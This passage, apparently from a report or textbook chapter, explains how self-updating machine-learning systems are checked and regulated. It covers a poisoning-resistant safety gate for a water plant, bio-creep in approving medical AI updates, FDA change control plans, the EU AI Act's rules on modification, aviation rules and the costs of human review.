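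A monitor can do much more with different evidence, such as a forecast of what each change would do. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that regularly changes a water treatment plant's network addresses to confuse intruders. A badly timed change could delay commands to valves and pumps, so a neural network trained on the plant's records forecasts the effect of each proposed change. A gate rejects the change if the forecast shows a tank level or the water's acidity leaving its safe range. In 50 simulated runs, no value left its range, compared with five violations for a similar system. With so few runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence).

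But this gate has a weakness of its own, because the forecasting network is retrained on plant records that an attacker can poison. The team added a second check based on the fact that water doesn't appear or vanish:

mismatch = | change in volume − inflow + outflow |

With an inflow of 2.5 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 1.8, the volume should rise by 0.7 cubic metres an hour. If the recorded level stays flat, the mismatch is 0.7, twice the alarm limit of 0.35. The forecasting network may have learned to predict the false readings, but the physical rule hasn't changed. If the forecast suddenly stops matching the readings while the recorded flows and level still agree, the forecasting network is probably at fault.

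When the attacker poisoned 10% of the records, the gate approved an unsafe change in 78.5% of trials without these checks and 12.1% with them. The difference is large, but it's unclear how the team calculated these rates. They report 100 trials for each attack, which would give whole percentages if each trial either succeeded or failed.

The water-balance rule takes inflow and outflow from the commands sent to the valves and pumps, so it helps only while those records are genuine. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who falsified both the level readings and the command records could make the figures balance. A false change in volume of 0.3 cubic metres an hour would also stay under the limit.

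A second statistical test of users' reports adds little to the mail provider's protection against fake accounts, because both tests rely on the same clicks. The hand-labelled sample described earlier adds more, provided staff choose the messages at random rather than from users' reports.

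## Human approval and regulation of systems that change after release

ContaCT is a program that looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a specialist when it finds one. In its manufacturer's test, it flagged 87% of the scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and correctly left 89% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allowed its sale in 2018. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses ContaCT as an example of a product that its manufacturer may want to improve later, perhaps by retraining it on more scans. The test results apply only to the version tested. If a system retunes itself every week, each new version's accuracy is unknown until someone tests it.

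A regulator can freeze the system at release, approve every change separately, or approve in advance the rules by which the system may change.

Freezing a system means its test results still describe the version in use, but the conditions it's used in can still change. The FDA traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, and *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI, reports that AI devices on the market are still generally locked. It adds that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because it isn't a reportable event. A locked device can therefore lose accuracy for years without appearing in the database.

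Approving each new version separately lets a person examine it, but every approval takes time and money. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the paperwork and expense of a new assessment often lead manufacturers in Europe to sell a static model instead. Requiring approval for each change can therefore have the same effect as banning changes.

With advance approval, the regulator examines the rules for changes only once, and the manufacturer then applies them without seeking approval for each change. Safety then depends on the tests in those rules, and a series of changes can pass every test and still make the product worse.

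### How small losses add up to bio-creep

The problem first came up in drug trials. Some new drugs only have to be "non-inferior" to an existing drug, which means not worse by more than a set margin. Trials use a margin because they cannot prove that two drugs are exactly equal. But if each new drug only has to come within the margin of the latest one, every generation can be slightly worse than the last. Statisticians call this decline "bio-creep".

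Suppose a diagnostic program starts at 90% accuracy, and each new version passes the test if it is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the version before. Ten updates in a row could pass and still lower accuracy to 80%.

Comparing every version with the original prevents this, but it lets the program lose any improvement it has made. In the next example, the margin is again 1 point, and the program first improves and then declines.

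| Version | Accuracy | Test against the latest approved version | Test against the original | Test against every approved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | | | |
| 1 | 92% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 94% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 93% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 92% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 5 to 7 | 91% to 89% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 8 | 88% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The program ends at 88% under the first rule, 89% under the second and 93% under the third. Only the third rule preserves most of the improvement, because it keeps version 2 as a reference after newer versions have replaced it.

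These figures assume that the tests measure accuracy perfectly. Real tests use a sample of patients, so if a manufacturer submits enough bad versions, one will probably pass by luck, as with the candidate spam filters in the previous section.

Feng and colleagues use a stricter rule than simple non-inferiority. A new version must be better on at least one measure and within the margin on all the others. This still allows creep. With a margin of 5 points, one version can lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 points of specificity, and the next can lose 2.5 points of specificity and gain 1.25 points of sensitivity. Each passes, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. A manufacturer might cause this unintentionally by simplifying the program, switching to cheaper measurements, or repeatedly fitting its models too closely to the training data.

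### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for approving updates to a program that classifies patients as having a condition or not:

- "Blind" approves every update.
- "Reset" tests each update against the latest approved version, with a 5% chance of error per test.
- "Baseline" does the same but tests against the original version.
- "BAC" tests each update against every approved version and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
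- "BABR" also tests against every approved version, but limits bad approvals in relation to proven improvements.
- "Fixed" keeps the original version.

Only BAC and BABR guarantee anything about long-run errors while still allowing updates. Under BAC, an approval is bad if the new version would be an unacceptable replacement for any version approved earlier. The policy has an error budget of 0.2 for any window of 15 time steps, so

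α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ ≤ 0.2

where each α is the chance of wrongly approving one update and the sum covers the updates in the window. Spread evenly over 15 updates, this leaves each a chance of error of about 1.3%. The budget for an update becomes available again when that update leaves the window. Without a window, the policy would eventually use up its budget and could approve nothing more.

BAC compares an update with each approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad update can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so the chance of wrongly approving it is no greater than the chance of error in that one comparison, however many versions BAC has already approved.

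BABR gives the manufacturer more budget each time a version proves better than the previous "benchmark", which is the last version with a proven improvement. It keeps

expected bad approvals / expected (1 + new benchmarks) ≤ 0.2

A manufacturer can't inflate the denominator by switching between two equally good versions, because neither would prove better than the other.

The team ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives sensitivity; the results for specificity were similar. The first two columns show the sensitivity of the final approved version, and the last two show the average over the whole run, which falls when a policy delays approval of improvements.

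| Policy | Updates get steadily worse (final) | Updates improve, then alternate (final) | Retraining on growing data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

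Reset allowed bio-creep when the updates got steadily worse, losing about 7 points from the starting level. Baseline stopped that decline but did poorly when updates alternated between better and worse, because a version that had lost much of the earlier improvement could still pass a comparison with a weak original. BAC and BABR did well in both cases. They were at a disadvantage in the last two columns, where nearly every update was good and their caution only caused delay.

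These guarantees hold only while the patients and the data source stay the same. In another test, the accuracy of the current and proposed versions rose and fell at different times, so a version that was worse on average sometimes looked better. BAC approved such versions and averaged 68.7% accuracy over the run, compared with 71.2% for a program that never changed. Concept drift, the main reason to retune a system, can therefore invalidate the guarantees. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies policies meant to control errors while the data shift.

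### Change plans in the United States

The FDA's version of advance approval is the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device, and the FDA reviews both together. Since December 2022, US law has let the manufacturer make any change consistent with an authorized plan without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

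- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects from them.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the criteria that an update must meet, fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

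For a self-retuning system, the description sets the range of permitted changes, and the protocol defines the test a change must pass. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as changes that people make. So a retuner may update a medical device without human approval at the time if the FDA has already authorized that type of change and the way of testing it.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A significant change will probably need a new application if the update fails its criteria or the manufacturer departs from the protocol. A manufacturer that releases such a change without one is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can seek a court order or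 seize the devices. Minor changes that never needed an application fall outside the plan, but the manufacturer still has to document them.

One rule limits bio-creep between products. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA last reviewed, not a later version updated under the plan. The updated version can serve as a reference only after the FDA clears it in a new application. Within a single product, protection against bio-creep depends on the comparisons in the protocol.

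According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The manufacturer also checked that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients. The fixed targets stop overall accuracy from falling below the original standard. But the subgroup check compares each version only with the one before it, so accuracy for one group could decline over many updates.

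The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. It keeps the three parts. Like other FDA guidance, it is a recommendation, so a manufacturer may propose another way to comply with the law.

Few authorized AI devices have these plans. A research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher rate for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently. Dabek's team calls the low uptake a missed opportunity and says the barriers remain unidentified.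 Neither count shows whether devices with plans become more accurate or safer.

Dabek's team also found that manufacturers disclosed a modification protocol for 83% of the 43 plans and an impact assessment for 72%. The FDA asks for both, so the plans themselves may include them even where the public summaries don't. Doctors need this information to know when a device's behaviour may change. But the FDA also recommends publishing a summary of the tests an update must pass, and an attacker could use that summary to look for harm the tests don't cover.

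### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. A spam filter would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the Act addresses two failures that retuning can cause, feedback loops and data poisoning. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and must take measures against any such loop. The bank that stops lending to a group and then gets no evidence of its mistake is in roughly this kind of loop. The article also requires security against attackers, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It sets no numerical limits, such as the share of poisoned data that a system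 must withstand.

Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, systems that continue to learn are exempt for changes that the provider determined and documented in advance. The retuner can then adjust the system freely within the documented range, much as it can under an FDA plan.

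The Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must describe that range, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they define the first assessment. A narrow description makes new assessments more likely, while a very broad one could allow changes that nobody has properly tested.

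CERRE gives the example of a company that regularly retrains its recruitment software on the last twelve months of applications. The purpose and the type of data stay the same, but the software's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. Whether this counts as a routine update depends partly on what the provider assessed at the start. CERRE suggests that official guidelines list typical changes that count as routine updates and typical changes that don't, as existing guidance on medical device software does.

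Its hospital example is harder to fit into the rules. One program rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm during recovery. The provider retunes the first program within its documented range, and its ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. The second program may now receive a different mix of ratings from the one its own provider tested it on, which is a form of concept drift, so its alarms can get worse although nobody has changed it. Each program can comply with the rules on modification while the combination becomes less safe.

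These rules do not yet apply to most providers. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed high-risk use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate proposal to reform EU medical device law would add change plans like those in the United States. But *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and manufacturers of innovative devices often cannot do so.

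### Learning in aircraft

European aviation rules for machine learning are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a general framework for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2). The framework covers supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which involves finding patterns in unlabelled data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each field of aviation.

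These categories describe how a model learns and how it shares work with people, but not whether it may keep learning after approval. For example, a model can be trained once in a laboratory with supervised learning and then stay fixed the whole time it is in use.

EASA's outline of this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, links it to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section includes Article 15, so the aviation rules should eventually cover feedback loops and poisoning. The exception for changes determined in advance is in a different section, so manufacturers can't assume it will apply to aircraft. EASA's technical guidance is also still developing, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third edition among the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

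Aviation also has less room for trial and error than most medical software. A hospital can run a new diagnostic program alongside the old one and compare the two before anyone acts on the new program's results. An adaptive flight controller affects the aircraft as soon as it takes over, so a verified fallback matters more in aviation than a quick procedure for approving updates.

### What human review costs

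Whoever approves a change, the old version stays in use until the decision. The net benefit of reviewing an update is roughly

q × c × H − r × L

Here q is the share of proposed updates that are harmful, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one, and H is the harm an uncaught one does before someone reverses it. The harm per day from keeping the old version is r, and the length of the review in days is L.

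Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten updates to a spam filter would misfile 50,000 messages, and that reviewers catch 80% of these faulty updates. Review then prevents an average of 4,000 errors per update. If spammers have just changed their wording and an extra 1,120 pieces of spam get through each day until the update is released, a two-day review lets through 2,240 and is worthwhile. A one-week review lets through 7,840 and does more harm than good. In a quiet period, little extra spam gets through, so even a slow review does little harm. Delay does the most harm just after a sudden change, but that is also when an attacker may have corrupted the new data and careful review is most useful.

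The simulations by Feng and colleagues show how much sensitivity can be lost when cautious testing delays updates. When the manufacturer kept retraining on growing data, average sensitivity was 82.5% under the BAC policy, which waited for enough data to show that each update was acceptable, and 92.2% when every update took effect immediately. The simulations did not include human review, which would add to the delay. The resulting loss would depend on how much better the waiting updates were than the version in use.

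Reviewers also have limited attention, so c is likely to fall as the number of requests grows. In the spam example, if reviewers catch only 40% of harmful updates, the two-day review prevents 2,000 errors but adds 2,240. A provider could then do better without the review, even though reviewers still catch many harmful updates.

Some of the systems described earlier would give human reviewers a heavy workload. The ECHO detector sent Ericsson's experts about 750 requests a day, which would take more than twelve hours at one minute each. Stricter limits in ConfGuard sent over five times as many legitimate maintenance decisions to a person. These figures measure how much work reaches people, not how well they do it. The simulations in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* tested detectors, not the engineers who might start to ignore them. The argument that alarm fatigue occurs in this setting therefore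 relies more on plausible reasoning than on measurement. An attacker could make any such fatigue worse by provoking false alarms.

A designer can save reviewers' time by sending them only the changes that benefit from their judgement. An automatic gate can handle small changes within approved limits, and a return to a tested version can take effect before it is reviewed. Reviewers can then concentrate on changes outside the plan, such as a new purpose or a new source of data.

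Reviewers also need to check the combined effect of the changes periodically. Feng and colleagues found that their approval policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and that an automatic policy approve changes in between. To detect bio-creep, the experts would have to test the current version against the original and the best earlier version on the same fresh data.
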